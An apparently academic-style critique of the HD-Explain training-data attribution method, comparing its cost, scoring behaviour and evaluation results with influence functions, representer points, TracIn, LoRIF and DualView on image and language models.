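HD-Explain's scores don't add up to the model's output. In the worked example, the two training examples' scores add up to 5.48, while the model's probability for class 1 is 0.73 and its logit is 1. A third training example that the model already fitted perfectly would add its own score to the total without changing the output. By contrast, representer values sum to the logit, and SimplEx's weights give a sum that approximates it.

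HD-Explain's scores also don't estimate the effect of removing an example. Suppose the classifier has one parameter, w, its probability for class 1 is the sigmoid of wx, and training gives w = 1. The parameter gradients are −0.27 for the example at 1.5 and 0.55 for the example at 0.8. The Hessian is a single number that scales both by the same amount, so influence functions predict about twice as large an effect from removing the second example as from removing the first. The predicted effects also have opposite signs. Removing the example at 0.8 would make class 1 more probable at the test point, since its label is class 0, while removing the one at 1.5 would make it less probable. HD-Explain gives both examples positive scores and ranks the one at 1.5 far ahead.

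Given the finished model, HD-Explain's score for an example doesn't depend on whether the model trained on it. A new photograph would get exactly the same score as an identical one from the training set. HD-Explain returns training examples only because the user restricts the search to them, as with SimplEx's corpus. Training on an example can affect its score by changing the probabilities and gradients the model learns, but the formula can't separate that effect from what the model would have learned without the example.

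When the discrepancy is valid, Liu and Wang's theorem suggests that the average of κ is exactly the rate at which the KL divergence would fall if the data moved towards a fixed model in the best direction. The value of κ for one pair is then that pair's contribution to the rate. Influence functions instead describe how the model changes when someone alters the data.

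## How cost grows with the input, the model and the dataset

Sarvmaili and colleagues also recommend HD-Explain because it needs fewer computing resources than methods that work through the model's parameters. They compare it with influence functions, representer points and a version of TracIn that uses only the last checkpoint. They call a method practical if one machine with an A100 GPU can run it on all of ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

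| Method | Extra optimisation | Can cover the whole network | Practical for the whole network | Storage per training example grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes, to apply the inverse Hessian | Yes | No | Parameters |
| Representer points | Yes, to refit the last layer | No | No | Parameters of the last layer |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | No | Yes | No | Parameters |
| HD-Explain | No | Yes | Yes | Input dimension |

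Sarvmaili and colleagues then timed the methods on a cheaper machine with a GTX 1080 Ti. They restricted influence functions and TracIn to the last layer because both scaled badly. Representer points were fastest, since they need no automatic differentiation, followed by HD-Explain*, TracIn and influence functions. HD-Explain on raw inputs was faster than influence functions on every dataset, but the team claims a speed advantage over TracIn only on CIFAR-10.

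These timings are for last-layer versions of influence functions and TracIn, so they don't show how long either method would take on the whole network. They may also overstate the time the last-layer versions need. ResNet-18's last layer has 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights for CIFAR-10, so its Hessian takes only about 0.1 GB. A user can invert that matrix once and reuse the inverse for every test point, without an iterative solver.

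The last-layer gradients are just as easy to handle. Each entry is the error in one class's probability times one entry of the latent representation, so the dot product of two gradients is the dot product of the two examples' errors times the dot product of their representations. Storing the 10 errors and 512 representation entries for each example is enough to compute it, and a forward pass produces them all.

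### What each method computes and stores

Let n be the number of training examples (50,000), P the number of parameters (about 11 million), d the number of input values (3,072), m the length of the latent representation (512) and k the number of classes (10). The values in parentheses are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figures in the table apply when the user stores everything they can compute in advance, at 4 bytes a number. The query column excludes the test point's pass through the network.

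| Method | Work done once | Multiplications per test point | Numbers stored per example | Total for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent dot product | n forward passes | nm | m | 0.1 GB |
| Representer points | n forward passes and a refit of the last layer | about nm | m + k | 0.1 GB |
| HD-Explain* | n forward passes | about n(m + k) | m + k | 0.1 GB |
| HD-Explain | n forward and backward passes | about 4n(d + k) | 2d + k | 1.2 GB |
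| TracIn, last checkpoint | n forward and backward passes | nP | P | 2.2 TB |
| Influence functions | n forward and backward passes | nP, after applying the inverse Hessian | P | 2.2 TB |

HD-Explain caches 50,000 × 3,082 gradient entries, which take about 0.6 GB, and the inputs take roughly as much again. Storing the images at one byte per pixel value would cut the inputs to 0.15 GB. HD-Explain* needs little storage because it can rebuild each latent gradient from the class probabilities and the last layer's weights, which the user stores only once. TracIn's computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

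With an RBF kernel, HD-Explain needs four dot products to compare a test example with each training example. One is between their inputs, one is between their gradients, and the other two are between one example's input and the other's gradient. A linear kernel needs only the first two. Sarvmaili and colleagues found the linear kernel much faster in practice, though it retrieved the right examples less often.

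For one test point, the latent dot product takes about 26 million multiplications, HD-Explain 620 million and full parameter gradients 550 billion. A modern graphics processor can do any of these calculations quickly if the data is already in its memory, but 2.2 TB of gradients won't fit.

One-time preparation matters less for a dataset of this size. According to Reddy and colleagues, a backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so gradient methods take roughly three times as long to prepare as latent methods. But preparation requires only one pass through the data, while training normally requires many.

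A user can also recompute the gradients for each batch of test points instead of storing them. This saves terabytes of storage but requires another pass through the training set for each batch, so it suits explaining a few predictions better than running a service that explains every prediction.

The other way to reduce storage is to compress the parameter gradients. Sarvmaili and colleagues cite TRAK, a random-projection method, but did not test it. Projecting each gradient to 4,096 numbers would reduce the 2.2 TB to 0.8 GB, less than HD-Explain needs for its gradients and inputs together. HD-Explain therefore has a large storage advantage over uncompressed parameter gradients, but not over compressed ones or latent methods.

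### Larger inputs and smaller models

HD-Explain's storage doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it grows with the size of the input. Two medical datasets in the HD-Explain experiments contain colour images of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 values each. The ovarian cancer dataset has 20,000 of these images, and their cached gradients take 3.9 GB. Their latent representations take only 0.04 GB, because ResNet-18 averages over positions in the image before its last layer, which keeps each representation at 512 values whatever the image size.

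A colour image about 1,900 pixels square has 11 million values, as many as ResNet-18 has parameters, so its input gradient takes as much storage as a full parameter gradient. HD-Explain also saves no storage when the model is small. The logistic regression that Koh and Liang trained on hospital readmissions had 127 features, and so 127 weights, while HD-Explain's gradient would have 129 entries.

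HD-Explain is therefore most efficient, relative to parameter gradients, for a large network with small inputs. HD-Explain* avoids the problem of large inputs but omits the derivatives through the earlier layers.

### Shrinking parameter gradients

Random projection makes storage independent of the number of parameters, but projecting to few dimensions discards information. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the projected gradients a second time, so it can keep more dimensions in the first projection.

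The gradient of a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs is a matrix of 2.4 million numbers, one for each weight. LoGRA, an earlier method, multiplies this matrix by a random matrix on each side, which might shrink it to 768 by 192, or 147,456 numbers. LoRIF approximates the result as a single column times a single row, so it stores only 768 + 192 = 960 numbers. The approximation works because a few strong patterns account for much of a typical gradient matrix. Li, Le and colleagues found that, for the same amount of storage, a larger projection with one column and one row gave better results than a smaller projection with several of each.

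The curvature correction has to be compressed separately, because a full matrix for 147,456 gradient entries would take about 87 GB for this one layer. LoRIF keeps only the directions in which the training gradients vary most, which takes 2.4 GB for 4,096 directions. The influence score is then a multiple of the plain gradient dot product, minus a correction along the retained directions.

Li, Le and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries. To measure quality, they retrained the model on subsets of the data and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

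| Method | Storage | Query time | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent similarity | 0.33 GiB | 0.15 seconds | 0.01 |
| Gradient dot product | 575 GiB | 210 seconds | 0.06 |
| LoGRA, weaker projection | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoGRA, stronger projection | 144 GiB | 56 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoRIF, most accurate setting | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoRIF, compact setting | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
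| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |

EK-FAC stores only curvature statistics and recomputes the training gradients, so it needs little storage but takes 20 hours. Loading gradients from disk took 96 percent of LoGRA's 211-second query time, so reducing storage also reduces query time. With the same projection as LoGRA, LoRIF's two compressions cut the total to 7 seconds.

Leaving out the curvature correction saved almost no time but reduced the correlation from 0.31 to 0.06. Latent similarity needed by far the least compute per query, but its scores were almost useless for predicting the results of retraining.

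LoRIF also works on Apertus-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and 3.8 million of its fine-tuning examples. Each example's uncompressed gradient would take 280 GB at 4 bytes per number, but LoRIF used about 94 kilobytes per example. It used 334 GiB in total, compared with 1,815 GiB for LoGRA, and took 223 seconds for 1,000 queries instead of 1,088.

Retraining such a model repeatedly is impractical, so Li, Le and colleagues took one further training step on the retrieved examples and measured how much the probability of the queried answer rose. LoRIF scored 0.26 percent and LoGRA 0.18 percent. A larger LoRIF index scored 0.39 percent and still used less storage than LoGRA.

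LoRIF still has to compute a gradient for every example to build the index. Li, Le and colleagues shortened the training sequences to reduce this computation. In their large experiments, they also indexed fine-tuning data rather than the much larger collections of text used in pre-training.

Reddy and colleagues reduced the compute needed to build the index by computing gradients only for the last four blocks of a language model. The forward pass still runs through the whole network, but the backward pass can stop early. With 64 stored numbers per layer instead of 1,024, they processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. In their tests, two blocks gave noticeably worse results than four, and six or eight gave little improvement.

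Reddy and colleagues also found that the size of the projection hardly mattered, whereas Li, Le and colleagues found that a larger projection clearly helped. The two groups measured different things. Reddy and colleagues checked whether gradient similarity could identify the mathematics problems that a model had newly learned to solve, not whether it predicted the effect of retraining on less data. The best projection size probably depends on what the method is used for.

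### One test point or every pair

Explaining one prediction requires a score for each training example, so the computation per query grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Comparing every training example with every other takes much more computation and storage, both of which grow with the square of the dataset size. For CIFAR-10, the full matrix of comparisons has 50,000² = 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 GB. For the 939,343 examples that Reddy and colleagues processed, it would have about 880 billion entries and take up 3.5 TB.

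Instance attribution rarely needs the whole matrix. Explaining 100 predictions on CIFAR-10 takes 5 million scores. Sarvmaili and colleagues needed only each training image's score with itself to look for mislabeled images with HD-Explain.

A query can take fewer than n comparisons if the score is the dot product of two stored vectors, because a search index can group the vectors in advance and examine only the most promising groups. This works for latent representations and compressed gradients, but it can miss a good match. HD-Explain's RBF score isn't the dot product of two short vectors, so an index can at best provide a shortlist, which the user then has to rescore with the full kernel.

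### What fast Stein estimators save

The Stein discrepancy is the average of the whole matrix, so it depends on every pair of examples. Statisticians who use it to test a model have found several ways to avoid computing the full matrix.

The Nyström method computes the kernel only between a random subset of u examples and the full dataset of n examples, then uses these values to approximate the rest of the matrix. Kalinke, Szabó and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Nyström Kernel Stein Discrepancy Tests*, show that this reduces the cost from order n² to order nu + u³. The saving grows with the dataset if u grows more slowly than n^(2/3). They also prove that, under certain conditions on the kernel and the data, the faster test can detect departures from the model as small as the full test can.

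One set of experiments used u equal to the square root of n. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, u would be 224, and nu + u³ would be about 22 million, compared with 2.5 billion for n². The gain was smaller on the small datasets of random curves. With 200 curves and u set to four times the square root of n, the fast test took a little over half as long and was about as powerful.

The Nyström method could in principle speed up ranking too, but it might miss the most similar training examples. It would represent each training example by 224 numbers, so scoring one pair would take 224 multiplications instead of about 12,000. Kalinke and colleagues prove that the average is accurate, but they don't prove that each entry is. If a training image closely resembles the test image and neither resembles any of the 224 chosen images, the approximation would give the pair a score near zero, although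 it should rank first. A few such errors hardly change the average of 2.5 billion entries, but they can put the wrong examples in an explanation that shows only the top three.

Another approach replaces the RBF kernel with an average of cosine waves at random frequencies. Eguchi (2026), in *Task-Calibrated Random Features via Influence-Based Error Cancellation*, notes that this changes the cost from order n²d to order nd times the number of frequencies. For each frequency, an example has a feature vector with two entries per input dimension. The discrepancy is the squared length of the average of these vectors over the dataset, so examples don't have to be compared in pairs.

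Eguchi also reweights the frequencies to cancel the errors that matter most for the final result. This improved the estimate when the data clearly differed from the model, but when they nearly matched, putting the same effort into more frequencies worked better.

Storing feature vectors is an inefficient way to rank training examples. With 100 frequencies and CIFAR-10's 3,082 input and label dimensions, each example would have 616,400 feature entries. Storing them all would take 123 GB, about 100 times as much as HD-Explain needs to compute the exact scores. Comparing each training example with the average feature vector would give its score against the whole dataset, but that score would be the same for every test point.

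Huang and Niu (2025) point out in *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy* that a linear kernel also makes the time proportional to n, though the resulting test can miss differences that a richer kernel would detect. Their own method saves computation by calibrating the test without repeatedly refitting the model. This doesn't help a user of HD-Explain, who already has a trained model and doesn't need to calibrate a test.

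### Why distances discriminate less in high dimensions

HD-Explain's RBF kernel depends on distances, which distinguish examples less well as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose every pixel value is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two images with d pixel values then has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d), so the standard deviation is √(2/d) of the mean. That is 82 percent for 3 dimensions, 2.6 percent for 3,072 and 0.6 percent for 49,152. At the two larger sizes, nearly every training image is about equally far from the test image.

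The effect on the kernel depends on its width σ. With σ = 1, a typical pair of images in 3,072 dimensions has a kernel value of exp(−3,072), which ordinary software rounds to zero. A common remedy is the median heuristic, which Kalinke and colleagues used for their random curves. In its simplest form, it sets σ to the median distance between examples, which gives a typical pair a value of about 0.61. The middle 95 percent of pairs would then have values between 0.14 and 0.96 in 3 dimensions, but between 0.59 and 0.62 in 3,072 dimensions.

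A better kernel width prevents the RBF kernel values from vanishing, but it can't restore the contrast between them. It also can't change how the RBF kernel alone ranks the training examples, because a closer example has a higher value at any width. In HD-Explain, the width changes the balance between distance and the terms that depend on the model.

Suppose one training image is a copy of the test image with added random noise of standard deviation 0.1. Its squared distance from the test image is about 31, compared with 6,144 for a typical image. With σ = 1, the copy's kernel value is tiny but not zero, so HD-Explain can find it. Typical images all score zero, so the rest of the ranking is arbitrary. With the median heuristic, the copy's kernel value is almost 1 and a typical image's is 0.61, so a typical image can outrank the copy if its model terms are about 1.7 times as large. Because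 those terms include log-probabilities, a wide kernel would tend to favour images of the same class that the model classifies with high confidence.

The inverse multiquadric kernel is a compromise that falls much more slowly with distance than the RBF kernel. One common form is 1/√(1 + ‖x − x′‖²/2σ²). With σ = 1, a typical pair in the example gets a similarity of about 0.02 instead of zero. Sarvmaili and colleagues found that this kernel retrieved the right training image more often than the RBF kernel did.

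A user can also tune the width. Kalinke and colleagues used separate samples to choose the kernel parameter in their experiments on spherical data. Tuning has a clear target in a statistical test, because the test detects more false models with a better parameter. For an explanation, the user has to choose the target, and the best width for finding near copies could differ from the best width for finding examples that people consider helpful.

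Squared distances between real images are less tightly clustered than they would be if pixels were independent, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If 30 independent directions accounted for nearly all the variation, the relative spread of squared distances would be about 26 percent instead of 2.6 percent, even though the images still had 3,072 values. Latent representations are shorter and often vary mainly along a few directions, so this clustering may be less of a problem for HD-Explain*.

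## Whether the examples fit the particular test point and the particular model

A method can adapt to the test point without depending on the model. A nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels returns different training images for different photographs, but for a given photograph it returns the same images whether the network that classified it is well trained or broken. Representer points do depend on the model, through what its last layer learned, but they often give much the same examples for every test point in a class.

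### Finding the original of an altered image

Sarvmaili and colleagues measured fit to the test point with a retrieval experiment. They altered a training image slightly, used the result as the test point, and checked whether each method returned the original as its explanation. They call the share of successes the hit rate. The experiment covered CIFAR-10, the brain scans, the ovarian tissue images and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. It used 30 altered copies of each training image, for a total of more than 300,000 trials.

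One alteration added random noise with a standard deviation about one hundredth that of the pixel values. On these test points, HD-Explain and HD-Explain* both retrieved the original more than 80 percent of the time. Influence functions, representer points and TracIn, all applied to the last layer, did so at most 10 percent of the time.

They also measured coverage, the number of distinct training images in a set of explanations divided by the total number of images returned, counting repeats. If a method returns three images for each of 100 test points, coverage is 100 percent if all 300 are different and 1 percent if the same three appear every time. The three older methods scored between 10 and 50 percent and mostly repeated the same images for test points with the same predicted class. HD-Explain scored much higher.

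Low coverage reveals class-level explanations, but high coverage is easy to get. Choosing three images at random from 50,000 for each of 1,000 test points would give a coverage of about 97 percent. So the evidence that HD-Explain's examples are relevant as well as varied has to come from the hit rate.

### What the hit rate measures

Pixel distance alone, without using the network, would almost always find the original of a noisy copy. With pixel values scaled to a variance of 1, the noise moves a copy by a squared distance of about 0.3, compared with the 6,144 calculated earlier for a typical pair of images of this size. Taking square roots, the original is roughly 140 times closer than a typical training image, so it would rank first unless the dataset held another near-copy.

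Sarvmaili and colleagues include no such search in their quantitative comparison, although an appendix figure shows the examples a plain RBF kernel selects for one image beside those HD-Explain selects. A hit rate a little over 80 percent may be lower than pixel distance would achieve. This could be because the model terms in the kernel can favour images that the network classifies very confidently. Both medical datasets also contain duplicates, so a method that returned an exact duplicate of the original might have scored a miss.

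The low hit rates of the older methods are also hard to interpret. If the network fits the original image well, that image's parameter gradient is close to zero and removing the image would hardly change anything, so an influence function should give it a low score. In the ridge example, C had the same input as the test point but no influence, and the retrieval experiment would have counted a correct score of zero as a failure.

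The experiment therefore tests similarity, and only the two versions of HD-Explain, among the methods compared, were designed to measure it. Cosine similarity between latent representations or between parameter gradients would have been a fairer competitor. Sarvmaili and colleagues left out relative influence and other variants of the older methods because they thought these brought no fundamental improvement.

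HD-Explain*'s result shows that the last layer contained enough information to find the original. HD-Explain* used the same latent representations as the three older methods, so much of their failure must come from how they score examples.

### Flipped images and other kernels

The second alteration was a horizontal flip, which keeps the content of most photographs but moves nearly every pixel. HD-Explain's hit rate fell, while the hit rates of HD-Explain* and the older methods changed less. Sarvmaili and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of pixel similarity and suggest that users consider which layer to compare.

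The training procedure included random flips and added noise, so the networks had learned to treat an image and its mirror image alike. This helped HD-Explain*, which might have been less steady with a network trained without flips. Flipping is also a questionable change to make to SVHN images, because a mirrored 7 is no longer a 7.

The inverse multiquadric kernel had better coverage than the RBF kernel and a higher hit rate, most clearly on flipped images. Its advantage on flipped images makes sense because a flipped image may be as far from its original as an unrelated photograph is, and a kernel that falls slowly with distance lets the terms that depend on the model affect the ranking more. Even the linear kernel, the least accurate of the three, beat the older methods.

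### Colour, position and background

HD-Explain's top examples often look convincing. Sarvmaili and colleagues show brown frogs for a test image of a brown frog, deer on grass for a deer on grass, and brain scans in the same orientation as the test scan. They did not ask medical experts to assess the scans, and they say that interpreting them requires a specialist's judgement.

In an appendix on limitations, the HD-Explain paper reports that the top examples closely matched the test image in colour palette, object position and background, which raised the question of whether HD-Explain was too sensitive to low-level detail. The model was less confident about the weaker matches further down the ranking, which made the product of the two examples' log-density gradients smaller. The paper conjectures that the RBF similarity kept these images on the list. It recommends HD-Explain* to users who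 want to avoid this dependence on raw inputs.

Background can be a good reason for a match if the network relies on it. If a classifier recognises deer by the grass behind them, an attribution method should return other pictures with grass. But a pixel search would return the same pictures for a classifier that ignored the grass, so its results can't show whether the classifier relies on it.

Another of their experiments isolates the part of the kernel that depends on the model. When an example is compared with itself, the distance is zero, and with an RBF kernel the score becomes a constant plus the squared length of s, the vector of the input gradient and log-probabilities. Similarity between images therefore has no effect when training images are ranked by this self-score. Sarvmaili and colleagues changed the labels of 100 random CIFAR-10 training images in each of 30 runs and used the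 self-scores to look for them. HD-Explain showed little ability to find the changed labels, while HD-Explain* did better than the other last-layer methods. The model terms in HD-Explain, the raw-input version, therefore contained little information about which labels conflicted with what the network had learned, though they might still help to compare correctly labelled images.

One weakness of those terms is that input gradients shrink where the model is confident. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) sums the log-probability gradients of all the classes when training networks to ignore irrelevant features. The sum keeps information that HD-Explain loses by using only the gradient for the example's own label. In the earlier two-class example at x = 5, the sum is −0.99, while the gradient for class 1 alone is close to zero.

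### Three minimum requirements

Several years before HD-Explain, Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests that any similarity-based explanation should pass. One checks whether the explanation depends on the model, and the other two check whether users would find the example plausible.

- **Model randomization test:** rank the training examples with the trained model, then again with a copy whose parameters are random. The two rankings should have a correlation close to zero. This adapts a test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018 for saliency maps.
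- **Identical class test:** the top-ranked training example should have the label that the model predicts for the test point.
- **Identical subclass test:** merge the original classes at random into two large ones, train a model to tell these two apart, and check whether the top example comes from the test point's original class. If cats and frogs are both in class A, the explanation for a cat should be another cat.

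The tests used two image datasets, two text datasets and two tabular datasets with numerical features, and the models were logistic regression and small neural networks. Each test used 500 test points and ten repetitions. The table gives average success rates for the two class tests.

| Score | Randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, Euclidean distance | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
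| Raw inputs, cosine | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Last layer, Euclidean distance | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last layer, cosine | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Last layer, dot product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

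Scores computed from raw inputs always fail the randomization test, because changing the model's parameters can't change the ranking, so the correlation is exactly 1. They still do fairly well on the other two tests. On the subclass test, Euclidean distance between raw inputs did slightly better than either Euclidean distance or cosine in the last layer. A high score on the subclass test therefore doesn't prove that a method uses the model, and HD-Explain's hit rate has the same limitation.

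The last layer probably does poorly on subclasses because training a network to separate two merged classes does little to separate cats from frogs within one of them. For MobileNetV2, the largest network in the study, the cosine of last-layer representations found the right CIFAR-10 subclass 32 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for guessing within the correct merged class. Combining the representations from all the hidden layers raised the rate to 71 percent, above the 54 percent for the gradient cosine, but the combined measure failed the randomization test on other datasets.

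Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, the only score that did well on all three tests. Its almost perfect result on the identical class test is less impressive than it looks, because the formula already contains the labels. For logistic regression, the gradient cosine equals

cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

where r is the residual of an example, meaning the list of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. With two classes, cos(r, r′) is exactly 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. If the inputs are pixel values, which are never negative, an example with the wrong label can never get a positive score. Such a model passes the identical class test whatever it has learned, provided that some training image with the right label has a positive score.

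The subclass test is more informative because the subclasses don't appear in the formula. Hanawa and colleagues found that the residual part alone did no better than chance on it. They also tried a stricter version that required all of the top ten examples to come from the right subclass. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the gradient cosine passed the stricter version 1 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when only the top example counted. A user who sees a list of examples would therefore often see some from other subclasses.

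### How long gradients take over the ranking

Influence functions and gradient dot products did badly mainly because a few training examples had very long gradients. Suppose the test gradient and the gradient of a suitable training example both have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.9. Their dot product is then 0.9. An outlier's gradient points in a nearly unrelated direction, with a cosine of 0.05, but has length 50, so its dot product is 2.5 and it ranks first. The outlier also ranks above the suitable example for every other test point with which its cosine is at least slightly positive.

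The same argument applies to influence functions, which are dot products of gradients transformed by the inverse Hessian. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the lengths of these vectors for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Few training examples had very long vectors, but influence functions and gradient dot products selected only those examples. Both methods repeatedly selected the same images for test points of different classes.

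Cosine similarity divides out the vectors' lengths, giving 0.9 for the suitable example and 0.05 for the outlier. The identical class test compares success rates with and without this normalization. Normalizing influence functions in a similar way gives relative influence.

| Neural network | Influence, before | Influence, after | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
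| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| TREC, questions | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| AG News, articles | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle, table | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Segment, table | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

These results weaken the case for omitting relative influence from the HD-Explain experiments. They also show that gradient length is only part of the problem. On CIFAR-10, influence functions still scored almost at chance after dividing out the lengths, while the gradient cosine, which doesn't use the Hessian, scored 0.99.

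The problem on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to lie with the inverse Hessian. The Fisher kernel, which replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, scored 0.20 there, and its cosine version scored 0.93. For logistic regression, the two matrices are identical if computed exactly with the model's own probabilities, yet on CIFAR-10 the cosine versions scored 0.13 with the Hessian and 0.99 with the Fisher matrix. That difference must come from how the matrices were estimated or stabilised. A low score for influence functions in this study may reflect a poor numerical approximation as well as the wrong goal.

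Dividing out the gradient lengths can also discard useful information, since a long gradient often belongs to an example that affected the model. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* instead scores a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about the test point without them. This score is meant to credit examples for reducing uncertainty, not for having noisy labels.

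### Later results on larger networks

The study by Hanawa and colleagues used small models. Its convolutional networks had about 12,000 parameters and were trained on 5,000 or 5,500 images. It did not run influence functions on MobileNetV2 because computing the inverse Hessian took too long. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) repeated both class tests with a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 4,000 test images for each.

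The DualView paper compared four methods. Influence functions and representer points used the last layer. Gradient similarity compared the parameter gradients of the logits after random projection, and divided by the length of the training gradient. DualView resembles representer points but refits the last layer as a support vector machine. The weights of this classifier depend only on training examples near or beyond the margin between classes, so most examples contribute nothing and the explanations are short.

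They also adapted two tests from earlier work, including Koh and Liang's. For label poisoning, they changed some training labels and ranked the training images by total relevance over the test set, to see how early the mislabeled images appeared. For domain mismatch, they put an artificial mark on some training images of one class, so that the network learned to associate the mark with that class. They then marked test images from other classes and kept those that the network wrongly assigned to the class associated with the mark. A good explanation should return a marked training image. Each cell gives the result for MNIST first and CIFAR-10 second.

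| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass | Label poisoning | Domain mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.107 / 0.835 | 0.096 / 0.480 | 0.991 / 0.907 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Representer points | 0.763 / 0.614 | 0.300 / 0.358 | 0.499 / 0.532 | 1.000 / 0.597 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.979 / 0.868 | 0.968 / 0.841 | 0.108 / 0.276 | 0.947 / 0.500 |
| DualView | 0.979 / 0.868 | 0.663 / 0.486 | 0.709 / 0.826 | 0.758 / 0.430 |
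| Random choice | 0.100 / 0.100 | 0.100 / 0.100 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.030 / 0.030 |

Comparing gradients without their lengths again gave better results on ResNet-18, most clearly for subclasses. Influence functions again performed at chance on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they returned an example of the predicted class 83.5 percent of the time. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST network's last layer had too few parameters. Whatever the cause, the earlier average of 0.372 is a poor predictor of how influence functions will perform on a different network.

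Influence functions were by far the best method for finding wrong labels, but they never returned a marked image in the domain mismatch test. Gradient length probably explains both results. An image with a wrong label has a long gradient if the network fits it badly, while a marked image has a short one because the mark makes it easy to fit. The sensitivity to gradient length that makes influence functions useful for cleaning data can therefore prevent them from explaining an ordinary confident prediction.

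The domain mismatch test is a better check of fit to the model than the class tests, because the network's mistakes show that it relies on the mark. However, only 72 CIFAR-10 test images qualified, because the mark rarely caused mistakes on that dataset. Adding the same mark to two images also makes their pixels more alike, so a raw-pixel search might do well too, but Yolcu and colleagues did not include one.

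### When the top example belongs to another class

Hanawa and colleagues justify the identical class test by how users may react to explanations that fail it. A person who learns that a model classified an image as a cat because it resembled a dog may decide that the model is broken, even if the prediction is correct. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

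The requirement is reasonable for a method meant to support a prediction by showing similar cases, and they apply it only to such methods. It is less fair to influence functions. Koh and Liang's fish classifier learned partly from pictures of dogs, and an explanation that includes those pictures is correct if removing them from the training data would change the prediction.

The test could also penalise a method for revealing an error. It uses the predicted label, so if a network classifies a bird as a frog, the returned training image must be labelled "frog". Sarvmaili and colleagues show a similar case, in which a network misclassified a bird with low confidence and HD-Explain returned an example from outside the predicted class. They interpret this as a sign of the model's low confidence and a warning of a possible mistake. Influence functions and TracIn returned examples that matched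 the wrong prediction, which could have reassured a user.

But an example from another class is a useful warning only if it appears more often for wrong predictions than for correct ones. In tests by Hanawa and colleagues, the nearest CIFAR-10 image by pixel distance had the predicted label only 26 percent of the time, so a pixel search would give this warning for most test images. HD-Explain's label term does little to prevent such mismatches when the kernel is wide, because a different label adds only 2 to a squared distance that is typically in the thousands. Sarvmaili and colleagues say that HD-Explain can also select examples from other classes for correct predictions made with low confidence.

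A fairer test would report how often labels match, separately for correct and incorrect predictions, alongside the rates for pixel distance and for the model's confidence. If mismatches merely reflect low confidence, the user could look at the predicted probability instead. The HD-Explain paper shows a few chosen images and doesn't report these rates.

### A randomization test for HD-Explain

Sarvmaili and colleagues report no randomization test. HD-Explain's formula contains the model, so its scores must change when the parameters change. But we can't tell from the formula how much the ranking changes, particularly at the top, where users look.

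Replacing the trained network with a random one would also approximate the missing pixel baseline. A newly initialised classifier usually gives all classes roughly equal probabilities. With ten classes, each log-probability is then about −2.3, and the dot product of two examples' log-probability vectors is about 53 for every pair. If the input gradients are also small, the model terms barely differ between training images, so HD-Explain ranks the images almost entirely by pixel distance. A high correlation between the rankings from the trained and random networks would mean that training had added little to a search by pixel distance.

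HD-Explain uses the test point's predicted label, and a random network would usually predict a different one. That alone could change the ranking, even if the network's gradients contributed nothing. The test should therefore fix the label at the trained network's prediction and keep the training labels and kernel width unchanged. The gradient cosine needs the same precaution, because changing the test label can reverse the sign of its residual part.

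Randomizing one part of the network at a time would show where the dependence comes from. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023), which measures the importance of pixels, randomizes layers both cumulatively from the top down and one by one. It also includes a data randomization test, which shuffles the training labels and trains a network until it fits over 95 percent of them. Applying this test to HD-Explain would show whether the ranking reflects what the network learned about the classes. The kernel would have to use the original labels for both networks, because shuffled labels would change the scores directly.

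Interpreting the result would take some judgment. Hanawa and colleagues passed the cosine of last-layer representations even though its correlation reached 0.60 on one dataset, and they failed other scores for correlations above 0.7. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the parameters, as some measures of pixel importance did only because the researchers had discarded the plus and minus signs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that passing is necessary, but that a method can pass and still be useless for its purpose.

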